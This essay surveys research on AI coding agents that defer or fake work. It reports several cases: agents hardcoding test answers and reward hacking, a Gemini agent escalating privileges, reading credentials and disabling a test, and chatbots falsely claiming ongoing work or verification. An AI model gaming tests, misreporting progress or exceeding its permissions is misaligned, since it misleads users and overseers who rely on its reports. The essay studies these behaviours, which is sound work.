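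From February 2025 to April 2026, the overall rate of problems per user message fell, while the share that involved inaccurate reports rose. Because the total fell, the rising share doesn't mean that inaccurate reports became more frequent. Command-line sessions also became more common in the later months, and inaccurate reports made up a larger share of problems there (26.66%) than in code editors (20.36%). Within each type of session, the share still rose, but not by a statistically significant amount.

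Tang and colleagues could see the problem being solved in the logs of only 1,504 episodes, 9.33% of the total. In 91.49% of those, the agent fixed the problem after the developer objected, and in 2.99% it corrected itself. The difference suggests that agents don't go back to their own mistakes unless someone makes them, though the method accounts for part of it. An episode entered the data only if a developer had objected, so mistakes that an agent noticed and repaired first are mostly missing.

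### Two studies of debt

Al Mujahid and Imran (2026), in *"TODO: Fix the Mess Gemini Created"*, collected code comments that mention both AI and technical debt. Nearly all the examples they quote are people's remarks about code that came from a model, rather than TODOs written by a model. They searched public Python and JavaScript code on GitHub for phrases such as "generated by ChatGPT" and had 6,540 comments after removing duplicates. Of these, 96 also contained TODO, FIXME, HACK or XXX. They read all 96 and discarded 15 that were not about AI-written code or technical debt, leaving 81.

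The 6,540 comments are the distinct ones that mention AI. Most code written with a model's help probably has no such comment, so dividing 81 by 6,540 does not give the rate of TODOs in AI-written code. Al Mujahid and Imran call their results exploratory and do not claim a rate.

In 34 of the 81 comments, developers were unsure whether the code was right and left the checking for later. In 22 they blamed the AI for a fault, and in 19 they described it as helping with existing technical debt. One commented-out function contained only a note that Gemini had created the TODO and a line that would print "TODO implement me". One developer accepted a function from Copilot, GitHub's coding assistant, with the remark "I have no clue what the regex is doing" (a regex is a pattern for matching text).

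That remark differs from the TODO comments people write about their own code. Someone who writes "handle timeouts" knows at the time why the timeout is missing, even if they later forget. The developer with the regex never knew how it worked, so they would have to work it out from scratch even if they came back the next morning. In Naur's terms, nobody on the project ever held the theory of that function.

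Of the 81 comments, 17 (21%) concerned missing tests, compared with about 2% in an earlier collection of self-admitted technical debt (SATD) cited by Al Mujahid and Imran. But someone who writes "generated by ChatGPT" in a comment is probably already thinking about whether to trust the code, and that alone could lead to more remarks about testing.

Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026), in *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, use "debt" in yet another sense, for the issues that AI-assisted commits add to code. They examined 302,600 commits that carried explicit traces of one of five AI assistants, from 6,299 GitHub repositories. They checked each changed file before and after the commit, using programs that look for known faults without running the code, and found 484,366 new issues. Most (89.3%) were code smells, which are features that make code harder to maintain, such as unused variables. Another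 6.0% were errors likely to make the program fail, and 4.7% were security issues. The results have no category for TODO comments.

One of the issues is the fault from the running example, a call to `requests.get` without a timeout that the coding agent Devin added to a search tool in December 2024. The call was still there in the latest version that Liu and colleagues checked. Their software checks the code for the missing timeout, so it can find this fault even without a comment, whereas research on SATD would find it only if somebody had admitted it.

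At the time of the study, 22.7% of the issues that Liu and colleagues could track were still in the code. Comparing this figure with the removal rates for human TODOs is a poor way to judge how well projects clean up after AI. An unused variable takes a minute to delete, and a tool points it out automatically, while a TODO may stand for a week of work. More than half of the tracked issues were also less than three months old. And the study counts an issue as gone if somebody deleted or rewrote the whole file, which is how many of the comments studied by Zampetti and colleagues disappeared.

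The study also does not show that AI adds more debt than people do. Liu and colleagues did not compare AI-written commits with human ones because developers can use AI without leaving a trace, which makes it hard to be sure that any commit is purely human. The AI-written commits removed slightly more code smells than they added (439,817 against 432,748), but they added more errors and security issues than they fixed.

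### Direct counts

*Characterizing Self-Admitted Technical Debt Generated by AI Coding Agents* (Brahmi, Ouni and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a direct count. It compared 525 comments in which coding agents admitted technical debt with comments written by people. The agents' comments came from AIDev, a dataset of agents' contributions on GitHub. Most were about missing requirements and design problems, but some covered subjects specific to agents, including dependencies on other software and doubts about how to interpret the developer's prompt. The agents' comments were slightly more technical in detail than people's, but both often described a problem without making clear how to solve it.

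Brahmi and colleagues' summary of the study gives no rate. Interpreting the number 525 requires knowing how many pull requests it came from, and comparing agents with people requires the same figure for people. Other studies do compare the two, but on different measures. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) compares 2,275 merged pull requests from agents with as many from people on how complex the changes were and how often they introduced bugs. *AI Writes Code, Humans Pay the Debt* (2026) compares agents' solutions with human ones on duplication, complexity and violations of coding rules. These last three measures can miss stubs, because a function that only returns zero can do well on all of them.

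No sound count has turned up so far of how often agents leave TODOs and stubs in pull requests, compared with people doing similar work. Such a count would have to include functions that do nothing as well as comments with the right keyword, and exclude TODOs that the agent only moved between files. It would also miss a good deal if it covered only finished code. Tang and colleagues cite a study of 6,000 command-line sessions in which only 44% of the code that agents wrote survived into the final commits, so developers may have discarded many placeholders before anyone could count them.

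## A fix called temporary, and where the habit may come from

*Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking*, published in June 2025 by METR, an organisation that tests AI models, describes a case in which an agent left a temporary fix in place. The agent, running on Anthropic's model Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had to repair a program that measures how far apart two pieces of text are. It reportedly failed to fix the bug and hardcoded the expected answer, so that the program returned the right value for the input used in the test. If a test expects "kitten" and "sitting" to be three edits apart, a program changed in this way returns 3 for that pair and may be wrong for every other pair. The agent called the fix temporary in its reasoning but never removed it.

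All of this happened within one run, so the lack of memory between sessions doesn't explain it. The agent was still running and still responsible for the task, but it had no cue to go back, and the passing test was a reason to stop looking.

METR reportedly found reward hacking in 30.4% of runs on one family of AI research tasks, but estimated that it affected only about 1% to 2% of tasks overall. Both figures cover every kind of reward hacking, not just "temporary" hardcoded answers.

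Anthropic, the model's developer, already knew about this behaviour. Its system card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a report on the model's abilities and risks, has a section on the model's "excessive focus on passing tests". The model typically tried several general solutions first, running the tests and debugging when they failed. After repeated failures it sometimes wrote special cases for the tests it couldn't pass, or changed the tests to match its output. It often disclosed this in a comment, such as "special case for test XYZ".

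### Imitation, reward and context

Three explanations are possible for why a model writes "temporary" or "TODO" and moves on. They lead to different predictions, but all three could be true at once.

The simplest explanation is imitation. A language model first learns to predict text, including a lot of public code, and people's code is full of deferred work. Potdar and Shihab, cited above, also found that more experienced developers introduced more self-admitted technical debt, so removing beginners' code from the training data would not remove the habit.

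Training text also gives a skewed picture of what happens to TODOs. A copy of a repository shows every file as it stood on one day. Unresolved TODOs are visible in it, while a repaired function looks like any other. The copy is also more likely to include TODOs that last a long time. One that stays for 600 days is about 33 times as likely to be there on a randomly chosen day as one resolved after 18. Neglected comments would therefore make up a far larger share of the TODOs a model sees in such copies than of those programmers write, and the model would hardly ever see one resolved. Version histories do contain the repairs, but Zampetti and colleagues found that commit messages seldom mention them.

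If models leave TODOs because they imitate people, they should do so even before they are trained on tasks, and in the same places people do, such as where error handling belongs. They should leave them about as often whether or not a test would catch the missing code. A model that has read thousands of "temporary" fixes and almost no removals should also call its own fixes temporary without removing them.

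The reward explanation concerns a later stage of training, reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, and a program scores each attempt, often by running tests on the code. The training procedure then adjusts the model's weights to make the steps in high-scoring attempts more likely. Each attempt, called an episode, usually ends when the agent submits its work. Nobody maintains the code afterwards, so the score never reflects the problems that deferring a repair would cause later. If this explanation is right, we should expect agents to defer whatever the tests don't check, to do so more as training goes on, and to take shortcuts mainly after honest attempts have failed.

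According to the context explanation, a model defers work because of the situation it is working in. In a repository where every unfinished function carries a TODO, adding another fits the style of the code. A model running out of room for its answer can save space with a placeholder. If this is right, the same model should defer more in some situations than in others, with no change to its weights.

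### How a deferred patch earns full marks

A reward based on tests can fail to discourage deferral, or even encourage it. Suppose a model makes eight attempts at writing `fetch_prices`, and the tests use a server that always responds. Four attempts handle timeouts and pass. Two leave "TODO: handle timeouts" and also pass. The last two break something and fail. An attempt scores 1 if it passes all the tests and 0 otherwise, so the average is 6/8, or 0.75.

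One common kind of reinforcement learning compares each attempt with the average of its group, making attempts above the average more likely and those below it less likely. The table also shows what would happen if the score counted later repairs. It assumes that somebody eventually has to add the missing timeout and that this takes 0.6 off the patch's score. The average is then (4 × 1 + 2 × 0.4) / 8, or 0.6.

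| Attempts | Test score | Compared with average | Score with later cost | Compared with average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 finished patches | 1 | +0.25 | 1 | +0.40 |
| 2 deferred patches | 1 | +0.25 | 0.4 | −0.20 |
| 2 failed patches | 0 | −0.75 | 0 | −0.60 |

When the tests alone determine the reward, training strengthens the deferred patches exactly as much as the finished ones. Subtracting a penalty for the problems they cause later makes the deferred patches less likely. The 0.6 is invented, but any penalty above one third of the patch's value would put the deferred patches below the average in this group.

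Deferral can even score higher, because extra code creates more chances for mistakes. Suppose an attempt to handle timeouts passes the tests 80% of the time, and an attempt that skips them passes 95% of the time. The expected scores are 0.80 and 0.95, so training would gradually favour skipping. Once the later consequences are counted, skipping is worth only 0.95 × 0.4, or 0.38.

Adding a test with a server that never answers would make the deferred patches score 0, as they should. But a test covers only a gap that somebody thought of, and an agent may be able to recognise the test and special-case it, as the agent in METR's report did.

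A patch gets the same result on these scores whether it is marked "TODO", marked "temporary" or left without a comment. Reward can therefore explain why a model takes the shortcut, but not why the model labels it. The label most likely comes from human text, where programmers routinely admit to shortcuts. This imitation may help developers catch the model's shortcuts. Anthropic advises developers who use Claude 3.7 Sonnet to watch for comments that suggest special handling of tests, which works only as long as the model keeps writing them.

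### Evidence for the three explanations

Anthropic says that the special cases in Claude 3.7 Sonnet "emerged as a result of 'reward hacking' during reinforcement learning training". Its automated classifiers had found the pattern in training records, while tests with users had missed it because it was rare in normal use. Anthropic is in a better position to know the cause than anyone outside, and the model took shortcuts after repeated failures, as we would expect if reward hacking were the cause. But Anthropic has not published a comparison to test this, such as one between the same model trained with and without the rewards that could be hacked. It changed the training before release and says that this made the behaviour much rarer.

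Other agents take similar shortcuts. *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark for reward hacking, found explicit cases in both OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code. A language model judging the agents' work was very good at spotting the unambiguous cases, and extra tests hidden from the agents improved detection little. So a reader can often spot a hardcoded answer even when it passes the tests.

More recent evidence comes from models' reasoning as they work. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 describes cases from early in training in which the model speculated about a grader nobody had mentioned. In one, a user asked it to make a lesson go live on a date that had already passed. Instead of asking the user about the date, the model reasoned that "the grader's environment" might have a different clock. Anthropic writes that such cases imply that the model, at that stage, put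 appearing to succeed ahead of succeeding. Anthropic saw no clear instances of similarly explicit reasoning in the finished model, which also made fewer misleading claims about success than its predecessors.

The pattern continued in later models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of one model with different safeguards, reports that awareness of a grader increased during training and was lower in deployment settings. For Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) on Claude Opus 5, researchers used a tool that translates a model's internal activity into short descriptions. These often referred to a grader or hidden test, and to choices justified by what the grader would or wouldn't check. The researchers looked mostly at an early version of the model, and only at records that other monitoring had already flagged, so their findings can't show how common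 this is.

We would expect an increase during training if the reward explanation is right, and such an increase is hard to explain by imitation alone. But reasoning about a grader doesn't necessarily lead a model to leave a stub, since it could also conclude that it should finish the job.

Context has the most direct support as an explanation, because researchers can change it without changing the model. Gauthier found fewer placeholders when the same version of GPT-4 Turbo wrote its edits in a different format, and in *LLMigrate* omissions became more common as the segments grew longer. Neither experiment tested the effect of TODOs already in the surrounding code, so it is only a plausible guess that agents copy the habits of the repository they work in. The effect of length also doesn't rule out imitation, because people who write tutorials and forum answers abbreviate long programs too,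 and a model may have learned from them when to do so.

It is a reasonable hypothesis that agents learned to defer work by imitating people's code, but nobody appears to have shown that deferrals in the training text make agents defer. The evidence is that people's code contains many unresolved TODOs and models write similar ones. A direct test would train two models in the same way, one on ordinary code and one on the same code with the deferrals removed, and count the stubs and TODOs each writes. An easier test would compare one model before and after reinforcement learning. If the habit were already there before, reward could not have created it, though it might still have strengthened it.

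### Whether a model mentions what it left undone

A gap in the work does much less harm to whoever takes over if the agent reports it. Anthropic tests for this in four evaluations of what it calls diligence. It includes them among its alignment tests because, it says, early models missed important problems they couldn't see, whereas recent models increasingly notice a problem and still don't mention it. Anthropic suggests that a model may be too narrowly focused on its task, or may find it inconvenient to adjust.

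The evaluation closest to deferral tests whether a model discloses problems when it summarizes coding work. Anthropic gives the model a record of a session that did not fully succeed, presented as the model's own work. For example, some tests fail, a feature the user requested is missing, or the agent has made a design decision without approval. A user then asks for a status report or a pull request description, sometimes with encouragement ("Looks like you did a great job!"), but never asks whether anything went wrong. Claude Opus 4.8 failed to mention the important problems in 3.7% of cases, compared with 27.6% for Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier and generally more capable model. Anthropic reports that Opus 4.7, the direct predecessor of Opus 4.8, did almost as badly as Mythos Preview.

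In another evaluation, the model has to report a figure from data with a few broken measurements, using code that mishandles them, for instance by counting each as zero. In the running example, a failed request for a price would count as a price of zero in the average. Earlier models, especially Opus 4.5, often noticed that the code was questionable but reported the figure anyway. Opus 4.8 was the first Claude model that never reported a false figure in this evaluation.

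The other two evaluations test whether the model guesses. In the first, it has to work out what value a setting will have in a small program written to mislead, where a function quietly caps the number it receives. The model has to follow the value through several files. Opus 4.8 always did, while Opus 4.7 gave a wrong answer 25% of the time. In the second, a user asks for the exact command for a tool that was not in the training data. In one version, the model can't look the command up and should admit that it doesn't know. In the other, the user quotes a colleague's slightly wrong example, and the model should check it. Opus 4.8 scored almost perfectly on both versions.

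These are large improvements from one model to the next, so if the habit of passing over gaps came from human text, later training can evidently suppress much of it. Anthropic does not say what it changed, so the causes of both the habit and the improvement remain uncertain.

The summary test also measures candour, not how much work an agent defers, so an agent that left ten stubs and listed all ten would pass. Because the record came from elsewhere, the model was reporting on work it had not really done. It may be easier to be candid about such work than about one's own long effort, but the results can't show whether that is true for a model.

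Anthropic calls all four evaluations "toy" ones and says that, because they are simple and short, they are less predictive of long sessions, where the model is most likely to fail in these ways. The same system card gives five examples of how Opus 4.8 fell short of human researchers, and labels two of them "cheap verification skipped". A perfect score on a small program evidently doesn't mean that the model always checks its work on a big one.

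Anthropic kept using the evaluations. The card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, published twelve days after the one for Opus 4.8, includes all four. The July card for Opus 5 includes all but the one on summaries of coding work. Anthropic reports that Opus 5 caught every flawed dataset, as Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5 had, and scored close to the maximum on the unfamiliar command.

The investigation test in the July card is new. The model has to find out why a computing job is failing, and the evidence makes a healthy machine look faulty. The right answer is always to leave the machine alone, so a model can also do well by being slow to act. Anthropic says Opus 4.7 outscored Mythos 5 for this reason, rather than by being more thorough. Opus 5 got every problem right.

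The part of the July card more relevant to unfinished work is a broad audit, with about 3,200 simulated investigations per model. Among other things, it scores false claims that a task is complete and failures to disclose lazy behaviour earlier in the same session. In September, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) reported that the company had broadened its alignment tests to cover longer tasks, impossible tasks and scenarios modelled on real incidents, but that the testing still had limits.

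### Agents that don't stop when they should

*Knowing When to Stop* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) found that many agents keep working on a task after it becomes impossible, which would be surprising if they had simply learned to put work off. Its benchmark, ImpasseBench, adds twelve kinds of obstacle to 102 solvable repair tasks from ten Python projects. Six are barriers that only outside help can remove, such as source files the agent has no permission to change. Others prevent testing but leave the repair possible, or go away after a retry or two. In the last kind, the bug is already gone and the agent should say so.

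For each lasting obstacle, Chen and colleagues wrote down what an agent must see before it can know that it is stuck. With write-protected files, the agent must have an edit refused, then either check who owns the files or try to change the permissions and be refused. A program then marked the step where each run reached that point. This lets them distinguish an agent that gives up too soon from one that carries on too long, which they couldn't do from a score for the final patch.

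The study tested eight models, including GPT-5.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.5 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Kimi K2.5, in 19,371 runs of up to 80 steps each. When a barrier needed outside help, agents collected enough evidence of this in 98.6% of runs, after seven or eight steps on average. They then made another 38.9 tool calls on average, and about a third used all 80 steps. Even the basic setup let an agent stop honestly by submitting its work marked as unverified.

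One run with Gemini 3.5 Flash resembled the string-distance case but went further. The agent had to fix a bug in files it couldn't write to, and by the fifth step it had enough evidence to know that. It kept retrying the edit, tried to gain administrator rights and read protected credentials, disabled the failing test, and stopped when the budget ran out. Where a barrier required outside help, every such unsafe request that Chen and colleagues detected came after the agent had enough evidence to stop.

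Chen and colleagues attribute this persistence to training for completion, but they did not test that cause, for instance by comparing a model before and after such training. Their explanation is consistent with how the reward works. If the score depends on passing tests, an agent that stops at a barrier and explains why scores 0, while one that tries again with a 2% chance of success has an expected score of 0.02. The same scoring rule therefore favours both leaving out a timeout that no test checks and repeatedly trying to get past a locked file that makes the tests fail.

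The models differed too much for training on tests to be the full explanation. Kimi K2.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 ran into the limit in well over half of the runs with such barriers. The two versions of GPT-5.6 never did, and the two Qwen3-Coder models hardly ever did, because they tended to submit their work as unverified. The models' developers presumably all reward passing tests in some form, so the details of the training must matter a good deal.

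Chen and colleagues then gave the agents a tool for handing the problem to a person, told them when to use it, and repeated the runs. The table compares the same models on the same tasks, limited to those with barriers that needed outside help.

| After the agent had enough evidence | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Further tool calls, on average | 38.9 | 17.5 |
| Runs that ended within ten steps | 20.3% | 45.7% |
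| Runs that reached the 80-step limit | 34.0% | 6.7% |
| Runs with an unsafe request | 3.89% | 0.68% |

The weights were the same in both columns, so these differences come from context. A few lines of instructions and a tool that permitted the agents to stop undid much of whatever training had done to make them persist. The agents received the instructions and the tool together, so the experiment can't show which had the larger effect.

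The smaller Qwen model seldom used the tool. For this model, Chen and colleagues added a monitor to the harness that detected signs of a barrier and reminded the agent to review what it could still do. On a different set of tasks, the agent asked for help in 42.5% of the runs with such barriers, up from 16.3%. When an agent asked for help, a script removed the obstacle, and the share of successful repairs rose from 7.6% to 21.8%.

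The tool that made it easier to stop also caused some unnecessary deferral. When the fault was temporary, ten runs with the tool ended in a request for help and an empty patch, although the system would have recovered after two failed calls. Nine of these runs came from one version of GPT-5.6, whose success rate on recoverable faults fell from 70.1% to 63.7%. An instruction never to leave anything for later would cause the opposite mistake, because an agent blocked by a locked file should stop and say what remains.

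An agent that stops at the right moment may still describe its work poorly. Agents that asked for help had to fill in a ticket, a kind of handoff note that tells whoever takes over what they need to know. Chen and colleagues had GPT-5.6 judge 3,149 of these tickets without knowing which model had written them. It rated 74.1% as sufficient for the recipient to act on. Nearly all described the obstacle fully (99.7%) and clearly stated what help the agent needed. But 35.7% gave an incomplete account of the agent's progress, such as what it had changed, what was left to do and whether it had tested anything. A person who unlocks the files after reading such a ticket still has to work out how much of the repair is done.

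## Promises to report back later

A chatbot that writes "I'll get back to you when it's done" is deferring work, much like a programmer who writes a TODO comment. Someone who reads "TODO: handle timeouts" knows the job is still open, whereas a user who receives the promise believes the work is under way and so has no reason to do it themselves or look for another tool.

### Work that stops with the reply

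An ordinary chat model runs only while it is producing a reply. The user's message starts it, it may call tools, and once the reply ends, it does not run again until the next message.

TechRadar's *I can’t actually keep working on a long, manual task like this* describes a promise that ChatGPT failed to keep around the start of 2026. The technology site's editor for AI coverage had nine photos of printed tables, with about 250 entries on Britain's first registered black belts in Brazilian jiu-jitsu, and wanted a spreadsheet. ChatGPT recommended a "staged, clean build" and promised a download link in its next message. When the editor asked an hour later how much longer it would take, ChatGPT replied, "About 2–3 hours". The next day there was still no spreadsheet, and ChatGPT admitted that "everything I do has to happen inside an active reply window".

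In the admission, ChatGPT also said that the question about timing had "paused the build", but there was no build. A model's account of its own failure can be as unreliable as its original promise. The editor eventually had ChatGPT transcribe one page per reply and assembled the files by hand.

ChatGPT users had complained about this before. In *ChatGPT promises to come back but never does*, written on OpenAI's forum when GPT-4o was the current model (2024 or 2025), Andrew said that ChatGPT kept saying it would return with finished programming tasks. Another user, who relied on ChatGPT to make up for memory problems, sometimes noticed only weeks later that promised work had never arrived.

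Some users on the forum advised sending a message such as "How's it going?", which often got ChatGPT to resume the task. Nothing in the promise itself would trigger the work later, but a new message could. But one user sent such messages for two days and got only more promises, and the TechRadar editor's question got only an estimate.

Similar behaviour appeared in Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent. *GPT 5 responds with report back when done*, a post by Phillip_Loacker, reported that GPT-5 would say it had started a large task and would tell him when it was done, and then the thread would end. His version of Cursor dated from August 8, 2025, the day after OpenAI released GPT-5. He suspected that the model was trying to use a feature of OpenAI's own interface that Cursor didn't support. But he added that DeepSeek, another company's model, "does that quite often too", which counts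 against this explanation.

An agent in Cursor can take many steps before it hands control back to the user. In most such harnesses, the run ends when the model writes a message without calling a tool. If Cursor worked this way, the model ended the run by announcing the job without a tool call. Phillip_Loacker could sometimes reproduce the fault by giving the model a longer task or telling it to get back to him when done. That instruction makes sense for a colleague who works out of sight, and the model may have answered as a colleague would.

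These are individual complaints, so they don't show how often models make such promises. No one has established the cause. One forum user guessed that the promise "counts as a completion" in training, and the TechRadar editor suspected an urge to be helpful. It is at least as plausible that models are imitating people, who often write "I'll get back to you" and then do the work somewhere the text doesn't show.

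### A timer that was not running

In spring 2026, a TikTok user called Husk asked ChatGPT's voice mode to time him running a mile. About five seconds later, he said he was back. ChatGPT gave his time as 10 minutes and 12 seconds, according to Business Report's *ChatGPT’s Timer Limitation* (2026).

An interviewer showed the clip to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who called it "a known issue". Gizmodo's *Sam Altman Says It’ll Take Another Year* quotes his forecast from that April interview: "Maybe another year before something like that works well." Altman said the voice model could not start a timer or keep track of time. When Husk played this statement to ChatGPT, it replied, "I definitely have a time capability". It then gave a time of 7 minutes and 42 seconds for another mile he had supposedly run in moments.

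The clip doesn't show that ChatGPT "was programmed to lie", as Business Report concludes. Both answers are believable times for a mile, so the model may just have produced a number that suited the question.

A model that received the time of day with each message could time a run by subtracting the start from the finish, without anything running in the background. But a ten-minute countdown needs something to start the model, or at least sound an alarm, when nobody is speaking.

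OpenAI replaced the voice model on July 8. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026), the new model listens and speaks at the same time, and decides many times a second whether to talk, wait or use a tool. OpenAI credits this design with "a better sense of time" but doesn't mention timers. Husk tried the new model the same day. Dellinger reports in *OpenAI Just Can't Beat This TikToker* (2026) that Husk asked how many times the letter E appears in "seventeen", and it answered two instead of four, but this question didn't test its timekeeping.

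In August, OpenAI also made ChatGPT better at taking account of the user's local time, according to its *ChatGPT release notes*. The October version of *ChatGPT Voice*, OpenAI's help page for the feature, still lists no timer, so it is unclear whether ChatGPT can now time a run. Altman's year lasts until about April 2027.

### "It is running" and "I will check tomorrow"

When a model writes "It is running", it is describing the present. If no process exists, the statement is false as soon as the model writes it, and anyone who can inspect the system can find that out immediately.

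An agent that writes "I will check tomorrow" is making a commitment. Nobody can know today whether the agent will keep it, but we can find out now whether anything will start the agent tomorrow. If nothing will, the commitment is empty, even though it contains no false statement about the present. The agent could still do the check if the user happens to write again the next day.

ChatGPT told the TechRadar editor that "Stage 1 is in progress", as it later acknowledged, and this was a false report. The promised download link was an empty commitment. "About 2–3 hours" was both, since it implied that work was under way and that a result would follow. GPT-5 in Cursor also did both when it said that it had started and would inform the user later. The voice mode made false reports about the present, when it claimed to have a working timer, and about the past, when it gave a time for the mile.

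An agent has to check a process before describing it to avoid a false report. To avoid an empty commitment, it has to either arrange for something to start it again or change the promise. It can honestly say "Send me a message tomorrow and I'll check" in any chat, because that makes clear that the user has to message first.

### What makes the promise true

Suppose an agent working on `fetch_prices` writes, "I'll check after midnight whether the price server is still slow." A person who said this would normally keep that intention until then, as in Bratman's account of plans. The agent has no lasting memory, so something outside the model has to start a new run after midnight and supply the server's address, what counts as slow, and where to send the answer. The new run also needs permission to contact the server.

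OpenAI introduced Tasks, a scheduler for paying ChatGPT users, in January 2025, before the failures in Cursor and at TechRadar. According to Fortune (2025), users could have ChatGPT act at set times and notify them by email or phone. Cursor was a separate product without access to Tasks. At TechRadar, however, ChatGPT made its promise in a product that had a scheduler, apparently without scheduling anything.

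OpenAI has since extended the feature. *ChatGPT just got a feature you'll actually use every day* (Sood, 2026) describes a June version that could also monitor a topic and alert the user to meaningful updates. In August, OpenAI added tasks that start when an email arrives in Gmail, a message appears in a Slack channel or a pull request changes on GitHub.

OpenAI's current documentation, *Scheduled tasks in ChatGPT*, gives the example of a user who writes, "Let me know when my package is delivered." ChatGPT sets up an hourly check of the user's email and displays a confirmation, so it can truthfully answer, "I'll let you know." A blanket rule against such promises would make the model turn down work it can do.

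Whether an agent can keep a promise to report back can depend on the user's plan and on whether the conversation is typed or spoken. On an eligible paid plan, an agent that says "I'll look again in an hour" can schedule that check, but a free account can run a recurring task no more than once a day. OpenAI also says that scheduled tasks do not support voice chats, so an agent may be unable to keep a promise in a spoken conversation that it could keep in a typed one.

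A task can also start on time without the files it needs. One created inside a ChatGPT project cannot open the files stored there. If the TechRadar editor had put the nine photos in a project and scheduled the transcription from it, the new run could not have read them. A task may also pause before it is due if the user deletes or archives the associated chat, if the task has been inactive, or if it needs approval for an action such as sending a message. A promise to report back may therefore fail even if the agent scheduled a task to keep it.

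Programmers who build on OpenAI's models can use a background job instead. OpenAI's *Background mode* explains the steps:

1. The programmer's software sends a request marked as a background job and gets back an identifier.
2. The model works on OpenAI's servers, even if the connection drops.
3. The software asks for the job's status every so often (every two seconds in OpenAI's example) for as long as the answer is "queued" or "in progress".
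4. When the status changes to a final one, the software collects the result.

Here "it is running" can be literally true, and the status shows whether it is. But the programmer's software still has to retrieve the result and pass it on to the user. To allow this, OpenAI keeps the response data for roughly ten minutes, so a program that first checks the next morning may be too late.

Some promises cover only a few seconds. A voice model that OpenAI released to programmers in 2026 can say short phrases such as "let me check that" and "checking your calendar" while it is working or using a tool. These phrases are true as long as the model is actually doing the work. A rule against every "let me check" would remove a useful signal that the connection is still working.

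Since September 29, some ChatGPT subscribers have also had access to "dots", agents with their own cloud computer. OpenAI says they can "keep making progress between conversations" and bring back results for review. Since late October, dots have also been able to text their users unprompted, in a test open to some American subscribers. An agent like this could truthfully promise to come back with a spreadsheet, provided it has the photos and can transcribe them. In an ordinary chat, ChatGPT still can't truthfully make that promise unless it starts a job or a scheduled task.

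### A watch that lapsed

A working trigger isn't enough if the agent has to keep renewing it. Anthropic's May 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.8 describes such a case from its researchers' use of the model before release. A user asked Claude to "babysit" a set of pull requests, which meant watching the automated tests that run on each proposed change and fixing any failures until every pull request was ready to merge. A pull request counts as green when it has no issues and red when it has any.

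The published excerpts begin at turn 1329, when the user posted a screenshot of a problem that Claude had not flagged. Claude confirmed it and explained that the "green" result was out of date because the tests had run before another change went in. By turn 1384, Claude reported that it had fixed the problem and was babysitting the tests. At turn 1423, the user pointed out that one pull request still wasn't green. Claude replied that its babysitters, separate agents it had launched to watch the tests, "keep going quiet", and that it would switch to spot checks. At turn 1463, the user found a red pull request and asked whether Claude was babysitting at all.

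At turn 1525, Claude explained that each babysitter exited after a single exchange, even if it had said that it was "polling in background". Claude had treated "agent spawned" as "agent watching". It had accepted the same kind of false report from the babysitters that it was passing on to the user.

Claude also admitted that it already had a note about this fault in its memory files and hadn't applied it consistently. Anthropic adds that Claude wrote itself a rule about proper babysitting after the user's second correction, then broke it several times. Claude therefore had the knowledge but lacked a cue to use it before launching another babysitter or writing another status report.

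Claude then changed the design so that the main session would wake up at intervals, launch an agent for one check, decide what to do, and set the next wake-up. Around turn 1682, Claude found that its checks had been querying the wrong source and mistaking failed tests for pending ones. During that period, "it is running" may have been true, but the monitoring couldn't catch the failures it was meant to catch.

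At turn 2739, more than a thousand turns later, the user asked, "are you actually babysitting?" Claude answered, "Honestly — no." The scheduled wake-up had lapsed several turns earlier, when the conversation moved on to questions about the software's architecture. Claude had not set a new one but had kept writing "running" in its recaps. Claude then promised to restart the watch "for real now".

Claude's commitment was backed by the wake-ups it set, but became a false report when they stopped and the recaps didn't change. Each wake-up depended on Claude to set the next one, so a change of subject was enough to end them. As with the "temporary" fix in METR's report, memory loss between sessions wasn't the cause. A recurring check that the harness runs until the tests pass would avoid this problem. ChatGPT's monitoring tasks can work roughly this way, since they repeat and can stop when they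 meet a defined end condition.

Anthropic chose this incident from problems that people had flagged by hand in a sample of about 5,600 sessions, so it doesn't show how often such incidents happen. The same model did well on Anthropic's diligence tests, which are much shorter.

In another incident from the card, Claude did report back as promised, but the report was wrong. A researcher questioned which model had produced a set of transcripts. Claude sent a helper agent to investigate and said it would relay the findings when the helper finished. The helper couldn't settle the question and offered Opus 4.7 as a guess, with a warning. Claude checked only some side details, then passed on the guess without the warning and told the researcher, "I verified this myself." The researcher eventually learned from the colleague who had made the dataset that the model was Haiku 4.5.

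## Progress files for agents that work in sessions

Claude had a note about the babysitting fault but repeated the fault because nothing made it consult the note at the right moment. Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* (2025) had already described a design in which a coding agent starts every session by reading its notes. It compares a long software project to one run by engineers in shifts, each arriving with no memory of the previous shift. The design is meant to let agents finish a program too big for one context window by working on it over many sessions.

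### Four ways to lose the thread

Anthropic found that even Claude Opus 4.5, running in a loop over many context windows, could not build a professional-quality web application from a short request such as "build a clone of claude.ai", even though the harness compacted the history when it grew too long.

Often the agent tried to build the whole application at once and ran out of context partway through a feature. The next session found half-built code with no documentation, had to guess what had happened, and spent much of its time getting the basic application to work again. A TODO comment would have helped, but the agent didn't write one because it had not decided to leave anything for later.

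Later in a project, an agent starting a new session would see that a good deal worked and declare the job finished. This mistake is easy to make from the repository alone, because the files show what earlier sessions built but contain no trace of a feature that nobody has started.

Anthropic reports two other problems. Claude tended to mark features as complete after testing parts of the code, without noticing that they failed when used in a browser. It also wasted time in sessions working out how to start the application.

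### The first session writes the list

The remedy begins with a session that prepares the project for the others. Anthropic calls it the "initializer agent" and the later ones "coding agents", but they differ only in the first prompt they receive. The model, tools and harness are the same. The first session creates four things:

- a setup script, `init.sh`, that starts the application for testing
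- a progress file, `claude-progress.txt`, in which each session logs what it did
- a list of every feature the finished program should have
- a first commit in Git, the program that stores the project's version history

For the claude.ai clone, the list had over 200 features. Each entry has a description, steps for checking the feature, and a field called `passes`, which is initially false. In this format, the missing timeout from the running example might look like this:

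```json
{
  "category": "functional",
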